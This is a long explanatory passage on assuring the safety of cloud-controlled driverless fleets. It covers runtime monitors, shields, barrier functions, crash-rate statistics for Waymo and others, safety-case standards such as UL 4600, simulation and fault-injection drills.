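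The cap works only if the numbers used to calculate it are accurate. If the monitor uses the dry-road figure on a wet road, it allows 19.1 m/s, and the car is still moving at 11 m/s after 40 metres. The monitor must also treat road as clear only once the sensors have confirmed that it is empty. If it treats road as clear because the sensors have detected nothing, the car may already be doing 25 m/s when an obstacle appears 40 metres ahead, and the cap then comes too late.

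The cap limits how fast the cloud can make a car go, but it allows a request for zero speed on any road, including the fast lane of a motorway.

### Where the 40 metres come from

A monitor that relies on the neural network it supervises to measure the clear distance ahead will repeat the network's mistakes. An earlier design called Perception Simplex therefore gives the monitor its own obstacle detector, a conventional program that groups the readings of a laser scanner. Designers can calculate how tall an obstacle must be at each distance for this detector to be guaranteed to detect it, and use that to find the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time.

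Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) state in *Synergistic Simplex* that the proof assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles. The proof also covers obstacles that move away from the car, so it suits a motorway with separate carriageways much better than a street that people cross on foot.

The main drawback is needless stops. In one simulated test, the driving network missed an obstacle in the next lane, which the car could have passed safely. With Perception Simplex, the car completed its route in one run out of ten, because the monitor usually braked to a halt. Bansal and colleagues then let the monitor use the network's estimate of the lane boundaries, so that the car only eased off the throttle for an obstacle in the next lane, and it completed seven runs out of ten. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car hit it every time without a monitor and stopped every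 time with either version of the monitor. In a second simulator, where the monitor could send the obstacle's position to the planning software, the car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs.

Bansal and colleagues prove that borrowing the lane estimate doesn't weaken the protection against missed obstacles, provided that lane detection is working and neither function depends on the other. But in their test, one neural network produced both outputs from the same camera and laser scanner, and low sun could plausibly spoil both outputs. By their formulas, the new monitor is then riskier than the stricter one but safer than none. If each fault has an even chance of spreading to the next component, the chance of unsafe behaviour is 50% with the stricter monitor, 62.5% with the new one and 75% with none.

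### Shields, barrier functions and responsibility rules

The speed cap deals with one danger on a straight road. Engineers have more general methods for deciding which commands to reject.

A shield is a program, computed in advance, that determines which actions are safe in each situation. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues designed it for learning algorithms in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). Engineers write the safety rule in formal logic and supply a simplified model of how the surroundings can respond. An algorithm then treats driving as a game against the modelled surroundings and finds every state from which the car can keep to the rule whatever they do. A car heading for a cliff has to slow down well before the edge, so the shield blocks any action that would make the fall unavoidable. The shield can offer the learner only safe actions, or replace an unsafe choice before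 the car carries it out. The guarantee applies from the start of training, however badly the learner performs.

Almost every action in traffic has a tiny chance of ending badly, so a shield that blocked all such actions would prevent the car from moving. A popular alternative blocks only actions that raise the danger by more than a set factor. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't guarantee a limit on overall risk, because several small risks, each allowed separately, can together exceed the limit.

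Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can both keep risk within a chosen limit and avoid restricting any learner that already meets that limit. Suppose a car is equally likely to be sent to street A or street B. Each street offers a careful option and a reckless one that always ends in a crash, and the limit on crash risk is 50%, an unrealistic figure chosen for simplicity. A learner that is reckless on only one street stays within the limit, while a learner that is reckless on both crashes every time. When the car is on A, the shield has no information about what the learner would have done on B. To guarantee the limit, it must therefore forbid the reckless option on at least one street, which restricts a learner that is reckless only there and was already within the limit. The shields that Heck and colleagues build stay within the limit and become less restrictive as they accumulate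 records of past decisions, but they can need a great many records.

A control barrier function assigns a number h to every state of the car. It is positive inside the safe set of states and zero at the edge. The controller may do anything that satisfies

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α sets how fast the car may use up its margin. At the edge, h may not fall any further, so the car stays inside.

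In the speed example, h can be the clear distance minus the stopping distance, with α at 1 per second. A car approaching a stationary obstacle at 19.1 m/s may still accelerate if this margin is 30 metres. It has to stop accelerating when the margin is 19 metres, brake at about 2.5 m/s² when it is 10 metres, and brake at 5.2 m/s² when there is none left. The braking builds up gradually, whereas a plain Simplex switch can go straight from no braking to an emergency stop.

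Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, tried this on a full-size truck that had to keep its distance from a vehicle braking hard in front of it. The first design failed because its model left out the complicated response of a heavy truck's brakes, so the truck slowed less than the calculation required. Alan and colleagues measured the difference and allowed for it in a second design, which kept the distance.

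Sensing errors have a similar effect. A controller that ignores them can let the system leave the safe set even when its calculations are correct, according to *ATOM-CBF* (2025). *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) shows that a suitably cautious barrier function still keeps the system in the original safe set if the errors are small, but only in a larger set if they are not.

Responsibility-sensitive safety is a set of traffic rules in mathematical form, which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. The rules cover following distance, cutting in, right of way and places with a poor view. For one car following another, the smallest permitted gap is

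gap = v × t + ½ × a × t² + (v + a × t)² ÷ (2 × b) − w² ÷ (2 × c)

- v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- t is the rear car's reaction time, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time.
- b is the braking that the rear car can be relied on to manage.
- c is the hardest that the front car might brake.

If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with t at 0.5 seconds, a at 2, b at 6 and c at 8 m/s², the required gap is 22 metres. But if the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops instantly, the rear car needs 47 metres. The formula doesn't allow for this, because it assumes no car slows down faster than c.

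| Method | What it guarantees | What the sensors must provide | Assumption about other road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | The car keeps to a formal rule, always or with a set probability | Which of the modelled situations the car is in | Their behaviour falls within the model |
| Control barrier function | The car stays in a defined set of safe states | Distances and speeds, with a known limit on the error | Their movements have known limits |
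| Responsibility-sensitive safety | The car doesn't cause a collision, though someone may still hit it | The position and speed of every relevant road user | They brake and accelerate within set limits |

All these methods suit an algorithm that keeps learning, because their guarantees do not depend on how it learns. The guarantees assume fixed values, such as braking strength, which go out of date as tyres wear and new kinds of vehicle appear on the road. If an algorithm corrects these values from operating data, the monitor itself becomes self-adapting, and the original proof no longer covers it.

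### Two papers from 2026

*Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) deals with a model that changes in operation. Its method, SAVE, follows the MAPE-K loop. Before deployment, engineers divide the operational design domain into situations, such as "few vessels nearby, short time to collision", and use test data to estimate how often each situation leads to another or to a failure. A program called a probabilistic model checker calculates the chance of failure from each starting point.

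While running, the system updates these estimates from what it encounters. If the chance of failure exceeds its limit, SAVE bars the system from continuing from the worst situation and recalculates. It repeats this until the chance is within the limit or it has excluded the maximum number of situations.

The test used a simplified model with one autonomous ship and two types of crewed vessel. Excluding a situation meant making an emergency stop. Vázquez and colleagues created 20 variants by randomly changing the probabilities. A fixed controller broke at least one limit in every variant, while SAVE, which could exclude up to four situations, found a controller that broke none in 14 of them.

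However, the limits were very loose. The chance of having too little time to react at some point in the next 50 situations had to stay below 99%, and the chance of a near collision below 95%. The 14 successes are evidence that the procedure can bring a probability back under a limit, but that is a weaker result than the word "guaranteed" suggests. The method allows stricter limits, but would presumably find fewer solutions with them.

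Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, address commands that are safe to follow for the next few seconds but take the car somewhere it shouldn't go. Waymo's cars had a similar problem when they drove into closed freeway lanes without hitting anything. Their monitor predicts the result of each command several steps ahead. Besides checking for collisions and the car's position on the road, it checks whether the car will stay out of restricted areas, reach its required checkpoints and have enough fuel to finish. If any check fails, the car slows down and keeps to its lane.

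Tsai and Hariri simulated one car in highway traffic and gave it faulty commands, with 108 runs for each method. Without a monitor, the car completed 44% of its missions. It also completed 44% with a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety, and that monitor detected none of the faulty missions. With the new monitor, the car completed 73%, and the number of restricted-area violations fell by roughly half. In a trial of 36 runs with a learned controller, completion rose from 28% to 75%.

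With the four-step prediction that Tsai and Hariri prefer, the monitor also rejected 8% of acceptable commands, or about one in 12. Rejections this frequent would annoy many robotaxi passengers.

In all 30 failed runs they examined, the backup had activated but hadn't been enough. They conclude that the monitor detects trouble fairly well but the backup is too weak. That seems fair, but 24 of the 30 failures involved ordinary driving safety, a category that includes dangerously small gaps as well as collisions. If the monitor rejects a command in heavy traffic, the car still needs somewhere safe to go.

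Neither method has been tried on a fleet, or on a real vehicle.

### Every monitor correct and the road blocked

When all 500 cars in a fleet are standing still, each one satisfies its own safety guarantee, because it has a stopping distance of zero, stays inside its barrier and doesn't drive into anyone. The cars that came to a halt on Wuhan's ring roads could have met all these conditions while stopped.

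Monitors are also likely to act at the same time, because they run the same code and often face the same weather. If fog reduces the clear view on a ring road to 10 metres, every monitor on that stretch caps its car at 8.4 m/s (about 19 mph) within a second or two. Each cap is right for the conditions ahead, but none of the calculations includes the human driver approaching from behind at 25 m/s. If the fleet has cars in every lane, that driver meets slow traffic across the whole road.

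A shared model that adapts could make this worse. If a fleet used SAVE and one car's data led SAVE to exclude a common situation, every other car in that situation would stop as soon as it received the new model. I infer this from the method, since the test had only one ship.

Adding vehicle-level guarantees would not enforce a rule such as "no more than 20 cars may stand in traffic lanes in this district", because the rule depends on where all the cars are, and no single car has that information. Ali and colleagues suggest a layer of regional servers between the vehicles and the central cloud for such coordination. They list certifying local fallbacks among the field's open problems, and don't describe any limit on stops that a road fleet already uses.

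### Limits for the whole fleet

Some fleet-level limits are already at least partly in use. In the table, "inference" marks an idea that follows from the failures and methods described so far but has no known deployment or published test on a driverless fleet.

| Limit | Status | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Early halt to new trips | Deployed as a human decision; an automatic trigger is an inference | People lose rides, often in an emergency |
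| Diverse software versions | Deployed temporarily in staged rollouts; permanent diversity is an inference | Twice the testing, and rare faults take longer to find |
| Separate regional controllers | Deployed in general cloud services; proposed for cloud-controlled machines | Spare servers in every region |
| Slow parameter changes | Simulated in warehouses; an inference for road fleets | Slow response when conditions really change |
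| Cap on simultaneous stops | Inference | Some cars drive further without supervision |
| Monitor for the dispatcher | Inference | Longer pickups |

Waymo halted new trips during the San Francisco blackout, but only after requests for help had built up. An automatic trigger could act sooner. In the earlier example with 800 cars and 70 agents, about 50 agents are busy when each car drives for 15 minutes between questions. A rule that halts new trips when 56 agents are busy would take effect when that interval falls to about 13 minutes, before a queue begins to form at 10.5 minutes. But normal and abnormal loads are so close that the rule might also halt new trips on a busy Saturday when nothing is wrong.

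Permanently splitting the fleet evenly between two versions of the driving software would halve the number of cars that one bad version can stop. There would also be twice as many versions that could fail, so the average number of stopped cars might not change. The benefit comes from avoiding very large stops, which are disproportionately hard to clear. But the two versions may share more faults than their developers expect. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs written separately to the same specification and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Each version would also cover only half the fleet's mileage, which would double the time needed to find a rare fault on the road.

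Separate regional controllers can confine a bad command to one city, provided that they don't all read the same faulty data.

Limiting how fast parameters can change gives people time to notice a bad trend. In the earlier example, a dispatcher raised the share of driving on riskier roads from 10% to 20%. If the share could rise by only one percentage point a day, the change would take ten days, and staff could investigate after two or three. The share would still reach 20% if nobody investigated.

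The same limit can be dangerous in an emergency. If the estimated value of a district can fall by no more than 5% an hour, it takes more than 13 hours to halve, and meanwhile the dispatcher keeps sending cars towards a gas leak. The operator could limit only increases in the estimate, so that the dispatcher can direct cars away from a district immediately but send more there only gradually. This works less well when keeping cars away is itself harmful, as when a district loses its service.

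A cap on simultaneous stops has to work for cars that have lost their connection. While cars are connected, the cloud could reserve an off-road stopping place for each one and update the reservation every few minutes, never assigning more cars to a place than it can hold. If 100 cars then lost contact on a road with 30 spaces nearby, 30 would use those spaces and the other 70 would drive on, unsupervised, to places further away. The operator would need an accurate list of stopping places.

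The cap can't be absolute, because a car with failed brakes or sensors has to stop where it is. If a shared fault disables the sensors on all 100 cars, the reserved places are no use.

An operator could also apply the Simplex design to dispatch. The learning dispatcher would be the complex controller, and a simple rule that sends the nearest free car would be the backup. A monitor between them would count the cars on each street and reject any assignment that would put a street over its limit. It would have to allow for old position data. If the data is 30 seconds old and a car can arrive every 10 seconds, three more cars may have entered the street since the last count. On a street with room for five, the monitor should therefore reject further assignments once it counts two cars.

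## Evidence that a changing system is safe

An engineer can check a short rule line by line, such as one that stops a dispatcher from sending a third car into a street. Most of a fleet's software is far too long to check this way, so operators also point to its record on the road. The strength of that evidence depends on how rare the harm is and whether the software that produced the record is still in use.

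### Miles without a death

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. US roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven.

By the same formula as for rare faults in a staged rollout, a fleet that causes R deaths per mile, each independent of the others, has a chance of e^(−R × n) of covering n miles without one. A clean record is good evidence against a rate of R or worse only if such a fleet would rarely have produced one. For confidence C, that chance can be no greater than 1 − C, so the shortest sufficient distance satisfies

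e^(−R × n) = 1 − C

n = −ln(1 − C) ÷ R

To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's fatality rate is no higher than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, its cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That distance is −ln(0.05), or about 3, divided by the fatality rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover it.

Waymo's fleet would cover those 275 million miles much sooner, in about 16 months at its pace in the first half of 2026. Waymo counts 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives a total of 170.7 million at the end of 2025, so the cars drove about 3.9 million miles a week in between.

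The formula applies only to a record with no deaths, regardless of who was at fault. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo car, and a person in another vehicle died. One death raises the required distance to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

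Measuring a fleet's death rate takes far more driving than showing that the rate is below a given limit. To estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, a fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles.

### When the software changes

The calculation also treats R as fixed, which is doubtful for a car that gets new software every few weeks. Waymo publishes rates for all its driverless miles together, pooling many software and hardware releases. It explains that splitting the miles by release would leave too few in each group, and that researchers pooled data in the same way when they studied automatic emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for describing the fleet's past record, but the pooled rate is weaker evidence about the latest release.

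The strictest response is to restart the count of miles and deaths after each release. A release in use for six weeks would cover about 23 million miles. If nobody died in that time, an assessor could be 95% confident only that the rate was below 13 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 12 times the human rate.

Conservative Bayesian inference is one way to give a new release partial credit for the miles driven by earlier releases. Discarding those miles is too harsh, since most of a new release is usually old code, but Waymo's school bus release of August 2025 showed that counting them all is too generous. An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts with a degree of belief in every possible crash rate and revises those beliefs as miles accumulate, but nobody can justify so many starting beliefs. In the conservative version, which researchers at City, University of London did much to develop,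 the assessor states one or two beliefs, and the calculation uses the least favourable combination of all the others.

Serious-injury crashes make a workable example. The human benchmark on Waymo's data page is 0.21 per million miles. Waymo's percentages imply that its cars had three such crashes in 271.3 million miles, which supports, at 95% confidence, a rate below 0.03. Suppose the engineers are also 95% sure that a new release is no worse than its predecessors. At worst the two doubts of 5% add up, leaving a 90% belief that the new release stays below 0.03. (Some statisticians would object to treating a confidence limit as a degree of belief.)

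The other 10% could lie anywhere. The least favourable place is just above the human rate, because a much worse release would soon reveal itself in crashes. After n miles without a serious-injury crash, the belief that the new release is at least as safe as human drivers is then

B × e^(−q × n) ÷ [B × e^(−q × n) + (1 − B) × e^(−p × n)]

- B is the starting belief, here 0.9.
- q is the rate supported by the old record, 0.03 per million miles.
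- p is the human rate, 0.21 per million miles.

| Starting belief in the new release | Crash-free miles needed for 95% | Time at 3.9 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.4 million | 30 days |
| 80% | 8.7 million | 16 days |
| 90% | 4.2 million | 8 days |

If the assessor gives the old record no credit, the formula from the previous section requires 14.3 million miles, or 26 days. Strong earlier evidence therefore shortens the wait by almost three weeks. Weak evidence doesn't shorten it at all, because the method uses the worst case for everything the assessor left unstated. For deaths, the old record is too short to provide a useful starting belief.

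The engineers' 95% is the weakest number in the example. Waymo's engineers presumably thought the August release was sound, since they shipped it. The company's record with past releases would be a better basis for the estimate. If one release in ten has introduced a serious fault, 95% confidence in the next one is too high.

The method also requires releases to be few enough to assess one at a time. Suppose a dispatcher updates itself 1,000 times a day, and each update has one chance in 10,000 of making the fleet less safe. After one day, the chance that at least one update has made the fleet less safe could reach 10%. An assessor would do better to make one safety argument that covers everything the updates could produce, which requires a monitor that limits what the dispatcher can do.

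### One fleet gains one year at a time

A failure that stops the whole fleet happens to the operator's system, so its rate is more naturally measured per year than per mile. By the same calculation, if a fleet runs for T years without such a failure, the highest rate compatible with that record at 95% confidence is 3 ÷ T failures per year.

| Years without a fleet-wide failure | Highest rate still possible at 95% confidence |
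|---|---|
| 1 | 3 a year |
| 5 | 1 every 20 months |
| 10 | 1 every 3.3 years |
| 30 | 1 every 10 years |

A fleet of 4,000 cars at Waymo's recent pace drives about 200 million miles a year, and a fleet of a million would drive 50 billion. The larger fleet would drive enough miles to answer almost any question about ordinary crashes. But a first year without a fleet-wide failure would still be consistent with an average rate as high as three a year. If the operator replaced its cloud software halfway through that year, part of the evidence would also be out of date.

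Dividing the cloud layer into cells helps a little. Ten separate cells that each run for a year provide ten cell-years of evidence, but only about faults that stay inside one cell.

At least four large failures are public: Cruise's two losses of contact in 2022, Waymo's backlog of requests in 2025 and the Wuhan outage of 2026. Waymo, Baidu, Cruise and Pony.ai have run driverless services for a combined total of roughly 15 years. That suggests about one large failure per operator every four years, with a 95% interval from about one every 18 months to one every 14 years. The true rate is probably higher, since an operator has little reason to publicise a failure that nobody filmed.

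### Waymo's crashes compared with those of human drivers

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the latest peer-reviewed comparison and covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving an injury, a serious injury or an airbag than human drivers in the same areas. The largest reduction was in injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, which were 96% rarer (95% interval 87% to 99%).

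On its data page, Waymo now applies the same methods to nearly five times the distance, though the page itself has not been peer reviewed. The intervals below are based on the number of Waymo's crashes and do not account for uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Outcome, up to June 2026 | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
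| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

Waymo employees wrote the 2025 study, which is a reason for caution, though anyone can check the crashes against federal records. Independent support came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal, compared Waymo with human drivers on crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* that Waymo had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers.

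That result rests on 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles, so its uncertainty interval, counting chance alone, is roughly 60% to 76%. It also varied widely by city. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports a rate 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4% higher in Austin. Waymo's own page reports injury crashes in San Francisco 90% below the benchmark. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and kinds of crash, so they don't contradict each other, but they aren't interchangeable.

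IIHS also had to judge which crashes a human driver would have reported, because operators must report much smaller collisions than people do. It kept 22% of 736 incidents. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a written test to make the same judgement on a similar set and kept 27%, including doubtful cases. If Waymo's driverless crashes rose in the same proportion, the reduction would be about 61% instead of 68%. That is still a large reduction, but the estimate isn't precise to the percentage point.

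A common criticism of comparisons with the average human driver is that the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and many who drive old cars. An insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, partly answers this. Compared with people in recent cars with modern driver assistance, Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injury, only slightly smaller reductions than against all drivers. No equivalent benchmark exists for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

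The Waymo and human crashes also happened on different kinds of streets. Jacobs points out that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was below 25 mph, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but the comparison excludes freeways, so it doesn't cover the trouble with closed freeway lanes in 2026.

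Many of Waymo's cars are also empty, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. Jang found that 28% of driverless crashes caused an injury, against 66% of comparable human ones. The driverless figure rose to 44% when the cars were occupied, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. That is a good defense of the overall drop in injury crashes, but it doesn't support claims that the crashes themselves are milder.

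Rear-end collisions show the smallest clear improvement. Waymo's cars had 88 with injuries, 48% fewer than the 169 the benchmark predicts, and these make up nearly half of all its injury crashes. Usually another vehicle hits the Waymo car. In rear-end crashes serious enough to compare, Jang found that driverless cars struck another vehicle about 0.12 times as often as another vehicle struck them (interval 0.05 to 0.23), compared with a ratio of 1 for human drivers. Jang acknowledges that abrupt braking could explain part of that imbalance, although there is no sign of this in the data. Crashes in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and is hit from behind would also count as rear-end collisions.

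Fleet management can also distort the crash data directly. Tow trucks removed only the automated car in 791 crashes and only the other party's vehicle in 159. The automated cars were usually standing still when hit, so greater damage is an unlikely explanation. Jang argues that operators tow a car whenever it can't resume driving by itself. A researcher who treated every tow as a sign of a severe crash would conclude that reversing collisions make up ten times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human-driven ones.

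### Fleet failures missing from the crash rate

Waymo's crash figures include collisions with a stopped Waymo car, but not stops in which nothing touches the car, however long they last. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nobody touched its vehicle, because police data on human drivers omit such vehicles too. So if a robotaxi stops across a lane and two drivers hit each other while swerving round it, the comparison doesn't count this as a Waymo crash.

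The collision rates include the 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco blackout only where a stop ended in a collision. They leave out the late ambulance, the hours that emergency dispatchers spent on hold, and the cars that passed school buses or entered closed lanes without hitting anything. They also count a trip as safe when the passenger was stranded for two hours on an elevated road.

Even collisions caused by a fleet stop would be hard to detect in the annual injury crash rate. At Waymo's current rate, a fleet driving 200 million miles a year would have about 134 injury crashes. In the earlier example, 100 cars standing on fast roads for two hours led to two expected collisions. If both injured someone, they would raise the annual rate by 1.5%, which is well within its ordinary variation. With one such stop every year, the operator could still report an 82% reduction in injury crashes.

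### A safety case for one kind of fleet stop

An operator can use a safety case to make an argument about failures that crash rates don't measure. Suppose 500 cars in a city depend on one cloud service, and the operator claims that if they all lose contact with it, at most 20 will be stopped in traffic lanes ten minutes later. Engineers can't test this claim by waiting for such a failure, so they divide it into smaller claims.

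| Subclaim | Evidence before release | Indicator in operation |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 2% of cars that lose contact are unable to leave the lane | Trials with the modem off on each type of road | Share of everyday lost connections that end with a car in a lane |
| No more than ten of the other cars fail to find a stopping place in time | A survey of places and a simulation of 500 cars looking for one | Cars without a reserved place, minute by minute |
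| The fault that cuts the connection doesn't also disable the driving system | A review of shared clocks, certificates and software | Lost connections in which the car also reports an onboard fault |
| A mistaken order can't make the cars stop in a lane | Tests that send false orders to the real software | Orders that reached more than 100 cars without a second approval |

Of the 20 cars allowed, the first subclaim permits ten (2% of 500) and the second permits another ten. This calculation applies only if the third and fourth subclaims hold, since the failure of either could leave hundreds of cars in the road.

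With these indicators, the operator can use small, frequent events to test a claim about a large, rare one. Suppose 400 cars individually lose contact in a month, in tunnels and other dead spots, for long enough to start their fallback. If 24 of them (6%) stop in a lane, the same rate in a failure affecting 500 cars would leave 30 stopped in lanes. The operator has then learned that its main claim is false without having a fleet-wide failure. The test is imperfect because a single car doesn't have to share the hard shoulder with others, which is why the second subclaim is needed.

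A safety case can also go out of date when the software hasn't changed. If the fleet grows to 1,000 cars, 2% is 20 cars, and the first subclaim uses up the whole allowance. Waymo's checks at dark traffic signals went out of date in much the same way. Engineers should revisit the affected rows whenever the fleet enters a new city, starts using a road without a shoulder or changes mobile network.

Waymo says it evaluates every candidate release against acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving behaviour and its operation, and that its safety case sets out why this process is adequate. Waymo's data page provides a check after deployment. This order is sensible, but the page covers only crashes, so it can't be used to check a claim about fleet stops.

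### What the standards ask for

Several overlapping documents guide engineers who write such arguments. Two of them are car standards. ISO 26262 covers parts that malfunction, and ISO 21448 covers parts that work as designed but aren't good enough, such as a camera that misses a dark object at night.

| Document | What it is | What it asks for | Learning in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | American standard for autonomous products | A safety case for the product and what supports it, with indicators that test its claims | The case has to address learned behaviour that changes after release |
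| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Specification for AI in road vehicles | Checks on data, testing and monitoring throughout an AI component's life | Includes continuous learning from real-world data |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Specification for cars that drive without constant supervision | Safe design, testing, monitoring and control of changes | Handles change as something to assess and test again |
| Assurance 2.0 | A method of argument, not a standard | Explicit reasoning and explicit counterarguments | The argument can grow in steps, but the method has no special rule for learning |

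UL 4600, written mainly by Philip Koopman, appeared in 2020. It lists many hazards and pitfalls that a safety case should consider, but sets no pass mark for driving performance. This suits a new technology, although two operators could both follow it and accept very different levels of risk. Of the four, it best suits the claim about 500 cars, because the argument has to cover networks and data as well as the vehicle.

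The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 to counter the habit of collecting only favourable evidence. Its users write down defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false, and either refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. A defeater for the second subclaim might be "lorries park in these places at night", which a survey done at noon wouldn't refute.

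In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to the development of an end-to-end driving system, in which a neural network learns the whole task from sensor data to driving. One of them works at Wayve, a London company that builds such systems. It is hard to make a safety case for such a network because engineers can't argue separately about how it perceives a cyclist and how it plans a way around them.

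Their case study therefore organises the argument around the work of building and running the car. It divides that work into setting requirements, testing, and operation after release, and splits these into 15 stages. The last four, taken from ISO/TS 5083, are monitoring, handling incidents, managing changes, and updating and maintaining the cars. At each stage engineers have to make claims about people, tools, methods, materials, working environment and measurement, which gives 90 places to check for a missing argument.

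Filling in all 90 items in the template would make engineers less likely to overlook things like how data labellers are trained, but it wouldn't show that any claim was true. The case study provides evidence about how to organise an argument and doesn't measure how safely the car drives. Its top claim also concerns a single vehicle, so an engineer could complete the whole template without considering what happens when 500 such vehicles stop together.

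None of these documents appears to provide a worked method for a cloud layer that learns online. ISO/PAS 8800 comes close on learning, but it covers AI in road vehicles, whereas a dispatcher runs in a data centre. "Continuous learning" can also mean collecting data, retraining the model and testing it before release, which is an easier problem. Chen and colleagues say that AMLAS, a well-known method for building safety cases for machine learning, doesn't fully address learning or adaptation at run time. They make a similar criticism of a framework that estimates the reliability of learned components from test data.

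Ali and colleagues list trustworthy pipelines for AI updates and the documentation of safety cases among the open problems of cloud control. For a cloud-controlled machine, they would want records of delays, data on how the cloud programs ran, tests of the local fallback, security evidence and proof of sound management. An operator could collect all of these for a dispatcher today, but there is no accepted rule for deciding when earlier evidence no longer applies to a program that has since changed.

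One possible rule, inferred from the methods above, would set fixed limits on what the dispatcher can learn and require tests of the fleet at those limits. The operator would save a copy of the learned values every hour. If an indicator left its permitted range, the dispatcher would stop learning and the operator would restore an older copy. The evidence would cover everything within the learning limits if the worst behaviour occurs at those limits, but that assumption could easily be wrong for a program with thousands of interacting numbers.

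### Simulation

Engineers can simulate a fatal situation as often as they like. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations provide useful evidence about deaths, which the road record is too short to provide. However, they cover only the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers have already caused, and a robotaxi may cause other kinds.

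Estimating a crash rate by simulation is harder. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that generates realistic traffic, including rare dangerous behaviour, and uses it to test the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system. In about 6,000 runs, the software was given perfect information about surrounding objects and traffic lights. It crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as a human driver.

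The simulated rate of one crash every 240 miles is hard to accept as a forecast, because a test car that crashed that often would soon be taken off the road. The planner may be that poor without a safety driver, or its connection to the simulator may have caused some of the crashes. Either way, each crash gives engineers something to investigate. A low simulated rate is much less useful, because the simulator may lack whatever causes real crashes.

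To simulate a fleet stop, the simulator would also have to model the mobile network, the servers, the remote agents and the recovery crews. Simple models of each exist, such as the queue of 800 cars, but the results of combining them would depend on guesses about how drivers react to 100 stalled robotaxis, and Wuhan is almost the only example of that happening.

### Causing the failure on purpose

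Fault injection removes some of the guesswork by deliberately causing failures in the real software. Netflix made the practice famous with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down the company's servers at random during working hours. Engineers at a robotaxi company could run a copy of the cloud layer, connect thousands of simulated cars to it, and then delay messages, corrupt a map or let a certificate expire.

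Simulated cars cost little, so operators can test larger fleets than they own. An operator with 4,000 vehicles could find out now whether its servers can reconnect a million vehicles after an outage, which it could not learn by driving its present fleet.

Such tests also provide evidence faster than normal operation does. Suppose the cloud layer loses contact with the cars three times a year. If engineers inject 300 different outages and the fallback works every time, they can be 95% confident that it fails in no more than 1% of outages. At a 1% failure rate, three outages a year would cause a fleet stop about once every 33 years on average. To support the same limit from normal operation alone, the operator would need 100 years without a fleet stop.

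Injecting outages saves time only if they resemble real ones. Pulling the same cable 300 times provides little more evidence than pulling it once, and engineers can inject only the faults they have thought of. The cause of the Wuhan outage has not been made public, so other companies can only guess which fault to reproduce. If it were published, every operator could add it to its tests.

A drill with real cars can test conditions that the laboratory leaves out. An operator could cut the connection to 20 cars on quiet streets at 3 a.m., with a safety driver in each, and count how many leave the lane. It could repeat the drill with 50 cars in the rain, and later on a ring road that the city has closed for the night. The drill should also cut off the tools that staff would use to help, since Cruise lost access to those tools when it lost contact with its cars in 2022.

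The fleet's staff need practice as much as the cars do. In one exercise, 30 people could call the operator's hotline for emergency services within ten minutes on a Saturday evening, with no warning to the staff on duty, to measure how long each caller waits. This would cost very little and endanger nobody.

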